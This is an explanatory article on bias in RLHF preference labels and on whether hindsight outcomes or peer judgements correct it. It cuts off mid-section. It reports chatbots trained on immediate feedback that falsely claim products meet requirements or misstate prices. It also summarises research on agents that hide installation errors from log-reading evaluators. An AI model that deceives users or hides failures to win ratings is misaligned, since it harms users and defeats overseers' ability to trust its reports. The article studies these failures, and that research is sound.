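# Whether outcomes or other people's judgments reduce bias in human preference labels

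## What a preference label is and how it can be biased

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on human judgements of their output. An annotator, who may be a paid worker, an expert or an ordinary user, reads two answers to the same prompt and records which one is better. That record is a preference label. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

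Preference labels contain errors, some of which are systematic. For example, annotators tend to favour longer answers and answers that agree with them, and a model trained on their choices can learn the same preferences. Telling annotators how a choice turned out, or what other people answered, might reduce these biases. Whether it does is hard to judge without knowing how errors get into a label and what it would mean for a label to be right.

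### From a comparison to a trained model

People collect preference labels because nobody has managed to write a formula for how good an answer is. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, Lambert gives the usual reason for relying on these labels, which is that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. Collection methods vary. In Anthropic's early research interface, the annotator held a conversation with the model and chose between two candidate replies. ChatGPT has at times shown users two replies side by side. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public site for comparing models, also lets visitors declare a tie.

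Some interfaces ask how much better the preferred answer is. A five-point scale has a tie in the middle, but the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work had no midpoint, so the annotator had to favour one answer. Most of this detail is lost before training because almost everyone reduces the judgement to one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 8*. "Chosen" means only that the annotator found it better than the other answer on the screen. Both may be wrong, but a model can still learn something from the pair.

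The next step turns choices into scores. Developers train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The standard recipe rests on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden quality u and makes the chance that a person picks A over B depend on the difference, Δu = u(A) − u(B):

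P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δu), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that A is chosen half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, A is chosen 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Oakland University's *Reward Model Training Demo* illustrates that only differences between scores matter, since adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula. It does this by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs, where r is the reward model's score.

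From then on, the reward model replaces the human judge. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that score well. *02 reward modeling*, an online tutorial, lists two alternatives. A developer can generate many answers and keep the highest-scoring one, or skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels, which is called direct preference optimisation. None of these methods involves rechecking the labels, so any regular pattern in them, wanted or not, can end up in the trained model.

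### A bias term in the formula

Now suppose that annotators respond to something besides quality. The formula needs one more term:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δu + bΔf)

Here f is a feature that should not affect the label, such as length. Δf is how much more of it A has than B, and b is how strongly annotators favor it. Suppose A is the worse answer, with Δu = −0.5, b = 1 and Δf = 1. Then Δu + bΔf = 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so annotators prefer the worse answer about 62% of the time, compared with 38% if they had no bias (b = 0).

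That 38% is noise, meaning error that varies in direction from label to label. Averaging independent labels reduces the noise but not the bias. If several annotators vote independently and the majority decides, the chance that the worse answer wins is as follows.

| Number of annotators | Without bias (b = 0) | With bias (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 62% |
| 5 | 28% | 72% |
| 25 | 10% | 90% |
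| 101 | under 1% | over 99% |

The columns mirror each other because −0.5 and 0.5 differ only in sign. Hiring more annotators normally reduces noise, but here it makes the wrong result nearly certain. High agreement among annotators doesn't rule out bias, since a shared bias also produces agreement. With more data, a reward model fitted to these labels settles on an estimate of +0.5 for A's lead over B, when the true figure is −0.5. If the bias were weaker, with Δf at 0.3, a large panel would still pick B, but the reward model would estimate B's lead at 0.2, less than half its real size.

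Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, fitted almost exactly this equation to real votes. LMSYS (2024), the group then behind the site, published the analysis that August. It gives each model a strength and adds separate coefficients for differences in length and in formatting, such as headers, bold text and lists. The length difference is relative to the combined length of the two answers, so 20 extra tokens (word fragments) count for little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens and for a lot between answers of 20 and 40. Length was the dominant style factor, and formatting mattered much less. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the day and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, later added emoji and emotional tone. The ranking in Scale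 AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also corrects for loading time, which is not a property of the text.

These are real preference labels from users, though the sites collected them to rank models. The estimates of b are less certain than the equation makes them look. An answer that works through its reasoning may be both longer and better, and the length coefficient would then include some of the effect of quality. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang raise this problem and say that settling it would require randomised trials.

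Further training can also enlarge a bias. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the case where f is agreement with the user's stated belief. They show mathematically that, to a first approximation, if answers that agree with the user score higher on average than those that don't, optimising against the reward model makes the language model agree more often. They also work out when bias in annotators' choices produces this difference in scores. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) starts from the same premise for a bias that depends on the annotator's state.

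### Less biased than what?

In the worked example, A was the worse answer by stipulation, but real annotation tasks don't specify which answer is worse. Calling labels biased, or less biased than before, therefore requires comparing them with a reference standard, and there are four main candidates.

Known facts are the firmest standard for checking preference labels. Lambert describes preference pairs that need no annotator, in which a correct solution to a maths problem beats an incorrect one, or a reply that obeys a checkable instruction beats one that ignores it. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji examined the judges instead. They had crowd workers, experts and language models compare machine-written answers with intentional flaws, and found a worrying bias in how the judges rated answers with factual errors. Facts can't settle every comparison, though, because an accurate answer can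 still confuse everyone who reads it.

Expert verdicts also cover questions where nobody can simply look up the answer but training helps. These verdicts are still judgements and may be biased, so it is relevant that Wu and Aji included experts among the judges they examined.

Measured outcomes avoid some of the bias in preference labels because they reflect an answer's effects rather than someone's impression of it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a health assistant that learns to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. Only a later measurement of the patients' health would expose the difference. But such measurements come late and cost money, and luck affects them, so sound advice is sometimes followed by a bad result.

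Relying on a person's own later verdict gives the final say to the person whose preference is at stake, which makes it attractive for advice and matters of taste. However, Lambert points out that preferences drift during and after labelling. A second verdict that differs from the first may be wiser, or it may only reflect this drift. People also sometimes defend an option they had rejected, which is called choice blindness.

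For taste and values, the first two standards mostly don't apply. Lambert, for example, asks which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a true reward function may not exist where people can judge an output only by subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences. In that case, Δu is not a hidden fact that annotators are trying to detect, and separating it from bΔf requires deciding which features should count. Someone who wants thorough answers and picks the longer one has made no mistake. According to the Arena analysis, what counts as a confounder is also partly a matter of interpretation.

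*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) adjusts a benchmark on which a language model, not a person, judges the answers. It estimates what the judge would have preferred had both answers been equally long, and this raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena's ranking is built from human votes, the same kind of votes in which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang found a strong effect of length. The higher correlation therefore shows that the correction brought the automatic judge closer to people, but not whether it made the judge more likely to favor the better answers.

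Without a correct answer, we can't mark an individual label wrong, and this is clearest when labels depend on values. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, rather than to choose between two outputs. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal annotators gave lower ones. These differences were systematic, although traits on their own explained only about 2% of the variation, against 27% for features of the prompts. No fact about the prompts can show which group is biased, and an average over everyone merely reflects who took part. We can still check whether people contradict themselves, or whether their answers change with things they would agree are irrelevant, such as which reply appeared first.

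### Responses that may not be preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues take up that weaker question, and they doubt that many annotation responses express a preference at all. They draw on opinion research. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers, which suggests that many had no opinion to report. People without an opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues call such a response a non-attitude. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and from a measurement artifact, as when an annotator misreads the task. The remaining responses are genuine preferences, which they acknowledge probably include choices between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer.

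Their diagnostics all test whether an annotator judges consistently when shown the same item again later, the same content in different words, the same two answers in the opposite order, or several items that involve the same value. Labels that change over time point to non-attitudes, and labels that change with the wording point to constructed preferences. Labels that change with the order of the answers suggest that the annotator was putting in little effort.

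They ran parts of this programme on PluriHarms and on PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. Both contain numerical ratings, so the results are only indirect evidence about pairwise preference labels. The same person's scores for near-identical items differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 PRISM pairs and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs. One PRISM annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version.

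Of 44 PRISM cases in which the item was identical, the coders judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 a genuine but unsettled preference. They classified all the inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. This is not a fully independent finding, because the coders used the type of content to help classify each case.

Ghafouri and colleagues computed an inconsistency ratio for each annotator, which compares how much the person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy or child harm, with how much they vary within random sets of that person's ratings. They report that filtering out annotators with high ratios flipped the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by more than 13 points on the 100-point scale.

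Their appendix supports a smaller claim. The 13.19 points is the gap between the average rating of annotators below the median ratio and that of annotators above it. If the two halves are equal in size, dropping the inconsistent half moves the overall mean by about half as much, six or seven points. To count flips, they repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the rating passed 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) changed classification when they drew only from the consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The headline number seems to come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

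The more consistent annotators rated content as more harmful (the correlation between the ratio and the mean rating was −0.65), so removing the less consistent ones changes the verdict as well as its precision. Filtering cannot establish that the new verdict is better, since there is no reference standard to show that the stricter half is right. The ratio may also be a poor measure of consistency, because the PluriHarms prompts range from harmless to plainly dangerous, and an annotator who draws fine distinctions within a theme will produce more variation there than one who condemns the whole theme.

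Consistency also doesn't reveal the kind of bias in the formula. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will pick it again next week, and again when the two answers swap places, so filtering for consistency would keep this annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues call consistency necessary but not sufficient for validity. They add that their diagnostics can only identify responses to exclude and cannot recover a preference that never existed. They leave open whether a reward model trained on filtered data performs better.

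### What an annotator might know before answering

Filtering works on labels that already exist. The alternative is to change what annotators know while they are labeling. In Metz and colleagues' formal description of feedback, every response depends on a "feedback state" that includes the person's knowledge and the information the interface offers. For an annotator choosing between two pieces of code, that extra information could take four forms.

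The labeler might see that program A crashed when someone ran it. This outcome information about an item she is judging is directly relevant to Δu for that pair. She might instead learn that a third of the programs she chose last week crashed. This outcome feedback on her earlier choices contains no information about the current pair, so it can help only by changing how she judges, for instance by weakening her preference for long, well-commented code.

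Information about other people's judgements may or may not include their reasons. If a labeller sees only that eight of ten colleagues chose A, she can't tell whether they noticed something or share her bias. The count may also act as an anchor, pulling her judgement towards it. If a colleague writes that A fails whenever the input is empty, she can test that claim against the code, provided she takes the trouble and the colleague's confidence doesn't persuade her first.

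## Showing the outcome before the annotator judges

Annotators usually have to guess how good a piece of advice is, because its value depends on what happens after someone acts on it, and they label it before then. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, proposes labeling after the outcome instead. Real outcomes arrive slowly and can hurt people, so a language model simulates what would have happened, and the annotator sees the simulation before choosing. This comes close to a direct test of outcome information in preference training, although the annotator in the training runs was also a language model.

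### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about televisions and then decides whether to buy one. When the conversation ends, the world is in some state s, which includes facts the customer can't see, such as the resolution of each screen. The customer is in some state of mind z, which the conversation has just shaped. Liang and colleagues write EU(s, z) for the benefit the customer can expect from then on, added up over all later steps, with distant steps counting for less. They define two values:

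Foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the customer's beliefs, b(s | z)

Hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from a world model, P(s | w)

A world model uses information w to predict the current state and the consequences of an action. An immediate rating reflects the foresight value, while a hindsight rating is meant to reflect the hindsight value.

In both formulas, the chatbot influences what the customer does next through z, as advice is meant to do. In the foresight formula, z also determines which world the customer expects to find. A chatbot can therefore raise its foresight value by making the customer more hopeful, without improving what the customer will get.

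In an example with made-up numbers, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. A suitable purchase has a value of +1, an unsuitable one −1, and leaving without buying 0. An honest chatbot says that no set qualifies, and the customer leaves, so the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. A second chatbot falsely claims that one set has 8K. The customer is 90% sure that this is true and buys the set, so the foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, while the hindsight value is −1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a customer who compares the two chatbots straight after the conversations prefers the second 69% of the time. If the customer first learns that the set lacks 8K, this falls to 27%.

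The raised expectation works like the bias term bΔf in the formula for biased labels. Here Δu is −1, and false hope adds 1.8. Every customer who believes the claim makes the same error, so collecting more labels wouldn't remove it. Training on these labels makes a model more likely to claim confidently that a product fits. Liang and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it.

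### Keeping the conversation out of the simulation

Simulated outcomes remove this incentive only if they don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. If the world model is given the conversation before it simulates the purchase, it may treat the false claim as fact and generate an outcome in which the new television shows 8K beautifully. The chatbot could then inflate the hindsight value in the same way as the foresight value. Liang and colleagues therefore leave the conversation out of the information the world model uses to infer the facts.

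With that separation, the world model doesn't have to be accurate for the method to help. Suppose it wrongly simulates the television as having 8K 20% of the time, and the chatbot's claims don't affect that rate. If a false claim persuades the customer to buy, the simulated purchase is still worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, which is worse than leaving.

Independent errors can still do damage if they are large. At an error rate of 60%, the simulated purchase would be worth +0.2, and training would favour any wording that got the customer to buy. The chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort the world model's mistakes, as Liang and colleagues correctly point out, but it can still gain by steering people towards whatever the world model overrates.

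The simulation also has to stop after some number of steps, N. If rewards at each step lie in a range of width R and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, stopping there changes the difference in value between two conversations by at most γ^(N+1)R/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is 9 if the simulation has no further steps, about 3.1 after 10 steps and under 0.05 after 50. Liang and colleagues use this bound to derive their main theorem, that an evaluator who sees far enough ahead chooses almost as if they could see the whole future. The theorem assumes that the evaluator weighs the observed outcome correctly, so it doesn't cover people who rate good advice poorly because bad luck followed it.

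### The shopping task

To test the method, Liang and colleagues built an artificial marketplace with ten kinds of product. Each round offers three options, each with a price and eight features, and the description of a feature may be positive, negative or missing. The chatbot has the full list, while the customer has to ask it about the features and, in some rounds, the prices. The customer has one requirement, such as 8K resolution, and sometimes also wants the cheapest option that meets it. After the conversation, the customer buys one of the three options or buys nothing.

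Each round's score, called true utility, depends on what the customer ended up with. Leaving without buying scores 0, and buying something that fails the customer's requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. In one round, the customer needed 8K, and the two televisions that had it were priced at $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the first scored 1 and buying the second scored 0.77. The product list shows which products are suitable and what they cost, so the reference standard is a known fact.

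The experiments compare immediate feedback with two levels of hindsight. With partial hindsight, the evaluator learns about the item the customer bought. With oracle hindsight, the evaluator gets all the outcome information, including what the other options were like.

In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, acted as the customer, simulated the outcome and then judged which of two stores had given better service. No person produced any of the training labels. The model produced 11,000 comparisons for each task, and 10,000 of these were used to train two chatbots, the smaller Meta models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

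Training on immediate feedback produced a chatbot that pleased simulated customers but served them badly. After reinforcement learning on those labels, Llama-2-7B had an average satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. Since no round can score below −1, at least 71% of rounds must have ended in an unsuitable purchase. Sending every customer away would have given a higher true utility. With partial hindsight, satisfaction fell to 0.41 but true utility rose to 0.18. Direct preference optimisation gave a similar pattern, with a true utility of −0.51 for immediate feedback and 0.18 for partial hindsight. Oracle hindsight also brought satisfaction closer to true utility.

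Liang and colleagues then replaced the large world model with the chatbot's own, much weaker model. True utility under reinforcement learning fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, which supports the claim that a rough simulation can be good enough. In this task, though, the simulator only has to determine whether a product has a feature. Predicting how a career change will go is much harder, and the result is weak evidence that a rough simulation would be good enough for that.

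Two further tasks, on restaurants and online courses, showed the same pattern. The effects also appeared on tests unrelated to shopping. On the hallucination part of TrustLLM, a benchmark of trustworthiness, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, another hallucination benchmark, the corresponding scores were 0.57, 0.50 and 0.58. The gap on HaluEval arose mainly because immediate feedback made the model worse, since hindsight barely changed its score.

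### What people said before and after they learned the outcome

Liang and colleagues first involved human participants at the evaluation stage, recruiting 200 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for online studies. They used ten shopping scenarios drawn at random from the test set. In each scenario, ten people used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback and ten used a version trained on partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, asked about the feature or the price, read the chatbot's pre-generated replies, and decided whether to buy.

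Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 right after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, and the regret rate is based on those choices.

| Chatbot's training | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
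| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings slightly favored the worse chatbot, but the gap was only 0.05, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1. Using them to decide which chatbot to release would have been almost random. The hindsight ratings favored the chatbot with the higher true utility by more than a point. Rating twice can't explain why one group's average fell from 3.74 to 2.65, because the other group also rated twice and its average hardly changed.

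Liang and colleagues found that people's immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but found no significant correlation for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback. This suggests that the bias in immediate ratings depends on the chatbot as well as the people rating it. Immediate ratings can be a reasonable guide to how useful an honest chatbot is, but become a poor one once the chatbot has been trained towards whatever raises them.

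### Does this show that outcomes improve human labels?

In the human study, people's ratings moved towards the truth when they learned a relevant fact, and a chatbot trained on simulated hindsight served people better than one trained on simulated immediate feedback. For annotation, the important question is whether people who see outcomes give labels that train a better model. The study did not test this, because no model in it learned from human hindsight ratings. Participants also scored one conversation at a time, so their ratings are not strictly preference labels.

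The evidence that the simulated judge matches human annotators comes from a small check. For each of ten scenarios from the training set, Liang and colleagues had 30 people talk to two stores' chatbots and choose the store they preferred. The majority agreed with Llama-3.1-70B in all ten. That result is still compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%, and a vote of 16 to 14 would count as a match just as a unanimous one would. The description of the check doesn't mention showing anyone an outcome, so the check seems to validate the judge's immediate preferences. The main study offers only indirect evidence on whether the judge reacts to bad news as people do.

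The kind of outcome also matters. Buyers learned whether a television had the feature they had been told to look for, a checkable fact that was settled before the purchase and didn't depend on chance. An annotator with the product list could have caught the false claim without a simulated purchase. Liang and colleagues don't compare their method with simply giving annotators the list, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from seeing consequences and how much from having the facts. For most advice, no such list exists and the outcome depends partly on luck, which creates other problems.

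Customers who didn't buy learned nothing between their two ratings. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that none of the TVs has 8K and the customer leaves, the customer doesn't discover the error and has no reason to lower the rating. True utility is 0 for that round, even though a purchase could have scored 1. Partial hindsight therefore helps customers correct their ratings after a bad purchase, but not after they miss a good one.

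Liang and colleagues report one case in which this gap appears to have shaped the chatbot's behaviour. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, preferably the cheapest, and couldn't see the prices. Options A and B had adjustable racks and cost $950 and $770, respectively. Option C cost $584, but the list didn't show whether it had them. After training on immediate feedback, Llama-2-7B told the customer that A and C had adjustable racks, and the customer bought C. After training on partial hindsight, it said that only A met the requirement, and the customer bought A.

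The second customer got a suitable machine but paid $180 more than necessary. Partial hindsight would show that the racks were adjustable, which invites a good rating, but would show nothing about B. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, which understates the problem because the statement that only A qualified was false. They accept that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to conceal or misstate prices. Oracle hindsight would expose the problem, but outside an artificial shop nobody can observe how every rejected option would have turned out.

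### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An earlier theory explains why missing facts do this kind of damage. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI agent that works on a computer while the evaluator sees only a log. The evaluator forms a belief about what really happened and prefers the log that suggests the better result on average. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it learns to reward how good the work looks from the log.

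The main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also switch off error messages during the installation, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures a little more than open ones, so a hidden failure subtracts 6.

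Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time. Attempting the installation is worth 1 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 on average with normal logging, and 3 with errors hidden. An evaluator who sees only the log, and finds no mention of CUDA in it, might think it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried. That log then looks worth 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2, whereas a log that shows the failure is worth −4. Averaged over successes and failures, hiding errors appears to be worth 4.5, so the evaluator prefers it to normal logging, which is worth 3.5.

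More suspicion would fix this case, since the evaluator prefers normal logging once they think a silent log is more than 83% likely to conceal a failure. But that much suspicion causes a different error if CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. The best policy is then to install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values that policy's log at −4.4, but values an attempt with normal logging at −2.5 because the failure is visible. The labels then favour attempting an installation that usually fails over correctly skipping it.

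In the first pattern, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, the agent's behaviour makes the evaluator overestimate its results by more than the best policy would, and the agent looks better as a result. In the second, overjustification, the agent gives up real value so that the evaluator underestimates its results less. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, and the behaviour the labels favour differs from the truly best behaviour, the favoured behaviour must show at least one of these patterns. Their experiments use a synthetic evaluator that follows the assumed formula, so they test the mathematics but not how people read logs.

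In this theory, showing evaluators everything solves the problem, which is the clearest theoretical argument for giving them outcome information. If an evaluator sees everything and follows the formula, enough of their comparisons will determine the true value of every outcome, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

When the evaluator can't observe everything, a developer could instead model what the evaluator believes and correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated settings where standard RLHF had failed. The method found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so a developer can't infer from the labels how the evaluator values each case.

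Liang and colleagues argue that their problem is different because the user's benefit depends on what the user does after the interaction, whereas in the earlier theory it is confined to the interaction. The formal setups do differ in this way, but the shopping task fits the situation that Lang and colleagues describe, because the television's resolution is a present fact that the chatbot can see and the customer can't. In both theories, the biased label comes from a belief that the AI system can influence, and the remedy is information from a source that the system doesn't control.

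That last condition may become harder to meet. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely reports that they are growing. Their analysis excludes such cases by assuming that what evaluators observe depends only on the state of the world. If the outcome information shown to an annotator is the AI system's own report, it could strengthen the bias.

### Ratings weeks after real advice

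Instead of simulating outcomes, researchers can also follow up with real people. In the largest relevant trial, from the UK AI Security Institute, 2,302 people in the UK talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Everyone answered questions about the conversation and their well-being straight afterwards, and about 95% returned two to three weeks later.

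About 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group. Their answers after the conversation only partly predicted this. People who intended to follow the advice were more likely to do so, as were people who found it surprising. Ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not reliably improve the prediction. Straight after the conversation, well-being was slightly lower among people who had discussed a problem than in the hobby group, but the two groups did not differ at the follow-up.

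Ratings given in hindsight can mislead. In a follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues asked whether the advice had made people feel better, and those who had followed it scored about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The gap was just as large in the control group, where people had only discussed hobbies. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion feels good, or perhaps people who follow through also tend to report that things went well. Either way, a developer who trained on these ratings would reward GPT-4o for higher scores that its advice on the problem didn't cause.

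The shopping study avoided this difficulty because the product list gave the value of each purchase. A person's later opinion about a job or a relationship is a weaker standard. The trial also relied on people's reports of whether they had followed the advice. It produced no preference labels because nobody chose between two answers.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) comes closer to this comparison. People used a language model in everyday life, rated its answers immediately, and reconsidered their ratings after acting on the answers. They often changed their ratings, particularly for accuracy and relevance. The paper suggests that immediate feedback may systematically overestimate a model's performance, because people notice fluency right away but see how useful an answer is only later. Frequent changes alone don't establish an overestimate, because ratings might have gone up as often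 as down.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports another three-week experiment, which randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, a challenging or a neutral chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers collected ratings of helpfulness along the way, as well as measures of people's social lives. The paper's title gives the main finding. A user might never connect this effect with any single answer, so someone rating one of those conversations, even a week later, would have little reason to mark it down.

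If companies wait for users to come back and report outcomes, their hindsight ratings will come from a self-selected group that could leave out the people with the worst outcomes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.018% of them, there were signs, such as an expression of regret, that a user had acted against their own values under Claude's influence. This figure is probably a lower bound, according to the paper, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so.

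### Hindsight without people, and foresight with better questions

Later work on hindsight has not shown whether findings from simulated labels hold for human labels. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies hindsight to agents that act in text-based environments, including a simulated web shop. A model, rather than a human annotator, scores a recorded action twice, once with the usual context and once with the result of the action added, such as the product page that opened. The action stays the same, so any change in the score comes from the added information. Because the environment produces that information, the agent can't get a better result through persuasive wording.

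Studies in related fields also rarely show participants outcomes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of people making decisions with AI help, only six of which told participants how their decisions turned out. There still seems to be no experiment in which people label pairs of answers after seeing outcomes and a model then trains on those labels.

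An easier option is to ask annotators to think further ahead. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked four anonymous replies to a request for advice, once for overall quality and once for long-term impact. For the long-term ranking, they imagined that the person followed the advice for several months. This ranking still relies on foresight because the experts get no new facts, so a reply that creates false hope can still rank well.

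The wording of the question can still change real preference labels. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) studied people who ask language models to settle subjective personal questions. Participants compared a model's original answers with answers from a version trained to act less like an oracle. Without special instructions, they chose the retrained version 46% of the time. When told to consider long-term goals such as self-discovery, they chose it 53% of the time. Both results differed significantly from an even split, though the second only barely (p = 0.048).

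The majority preference in that experiment reversed even though nobody learned how either answer had turned out. An experiment that shows annotators an outcome therefore needs a comparison group that is only asked to think about the long term. Without that group, part of the benefit attributed to the outcome information could come from the reminder that outcomes matter.

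## Feedback on how earlier choices turned out

Outcome feedback reduces bias only if annotators apply what they learn from it to new pairs. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of the annotators how their earlier choices turned out, then checking everyone's later labels against a reference standard.

Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with preference labels, for language models or any other AI system. Several studies come close, and a few test interventions that resemble outcome feedback. The rest of the evidence comes from research on judgment in general and on crowdsourcing.

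### Annotators who saw some results

Annotators sometimes see what their labels lead to. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people who use reinforcement learning in their daily work judged videos of agents in sessions of seven three-minute rounds. After each round, the models retrained for about two minutes and produced new videos, so participants could see the effect of their earlier choices. Both interfaces being compared provided this feedback, so the study can't show whether it helped.

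A robot can also show what it has learned through the questions it asks. In *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), people answered eight pairwise comparisons, some of them from a robot that chose its questions partly to reveal its current estimate of their preferences. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had a robot indicate its estimate of the correct next action, and found that this could improve people's teaching and their understanding of what the robot could do. Their participants gave demonstrations rather than preference labels. This matters because a teacher who knows what the robot hasn't learned can choose the next demonstration accordingly, while an annotator usually has to judge whatever pair comes up.

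Paid annotators tend to get feedback at the same time as other changes. *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024) reports that annotators who compared two responses agreed on 57.3% of labels in a first round and 73.2% in a second. For the second round, the researchers invited only the top 8% of annotators, offered $100 bonuses to the best quarter of them and sent feedback by direct message. Any of these changes could explain the rise, and annotators who agree more may still share a bias.

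*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) examines a different annotation task, in which people create conversations with a system that looks up documents before it answers. Seven internal annotators could communicate directly with the people who set the task, while 24 external annotators could do so only indirectly. The external group thought it less important to correct the passages the system retrieved, which the paper attributes to the weaker feedback. But the groups also differed in other ways, and the survey asked for opinions about the tool, which are weak evidence of how accurate anyone's work was.

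Comparing the same annotators before and after feedback wouldn't settle the question either, because their choices can change without it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of language-model answers twice, three days apart, with their earlier choices hidden and no feedback in between. They preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons.

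This much instability can be mistaken for learning. Suppose an annotator picks the better answer 80% of the time, with independent errors on each occasion. She will agree with herself 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), which happens to match the observed figure. On the second pass, without any feedback, she will correct 80% of her first-pass mistakes and get 20% of her earlier correct choices wrong. If a researcher showed her the mistakes between passes and retested only those, her accuracy on them would rise from zero to 80% even if the feedback had no effect.

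### Partial return and regret

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues ran the closest randomised experiments, reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They tested whether information, training or a differently worded question could make people's preference labels follow a chosen rule. Their annotators judged short paths taken by a delivery van on a grid, not text. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and collecting a coin earned one, while hitting a sheep lost 50 and an ordinary move lost one or two. The researchers taught all the annotators these rewards beforehand, but the learning algorithm later had to infer them from the labels.

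Two numbers describe how good a path is. In a world without chance events, they are:

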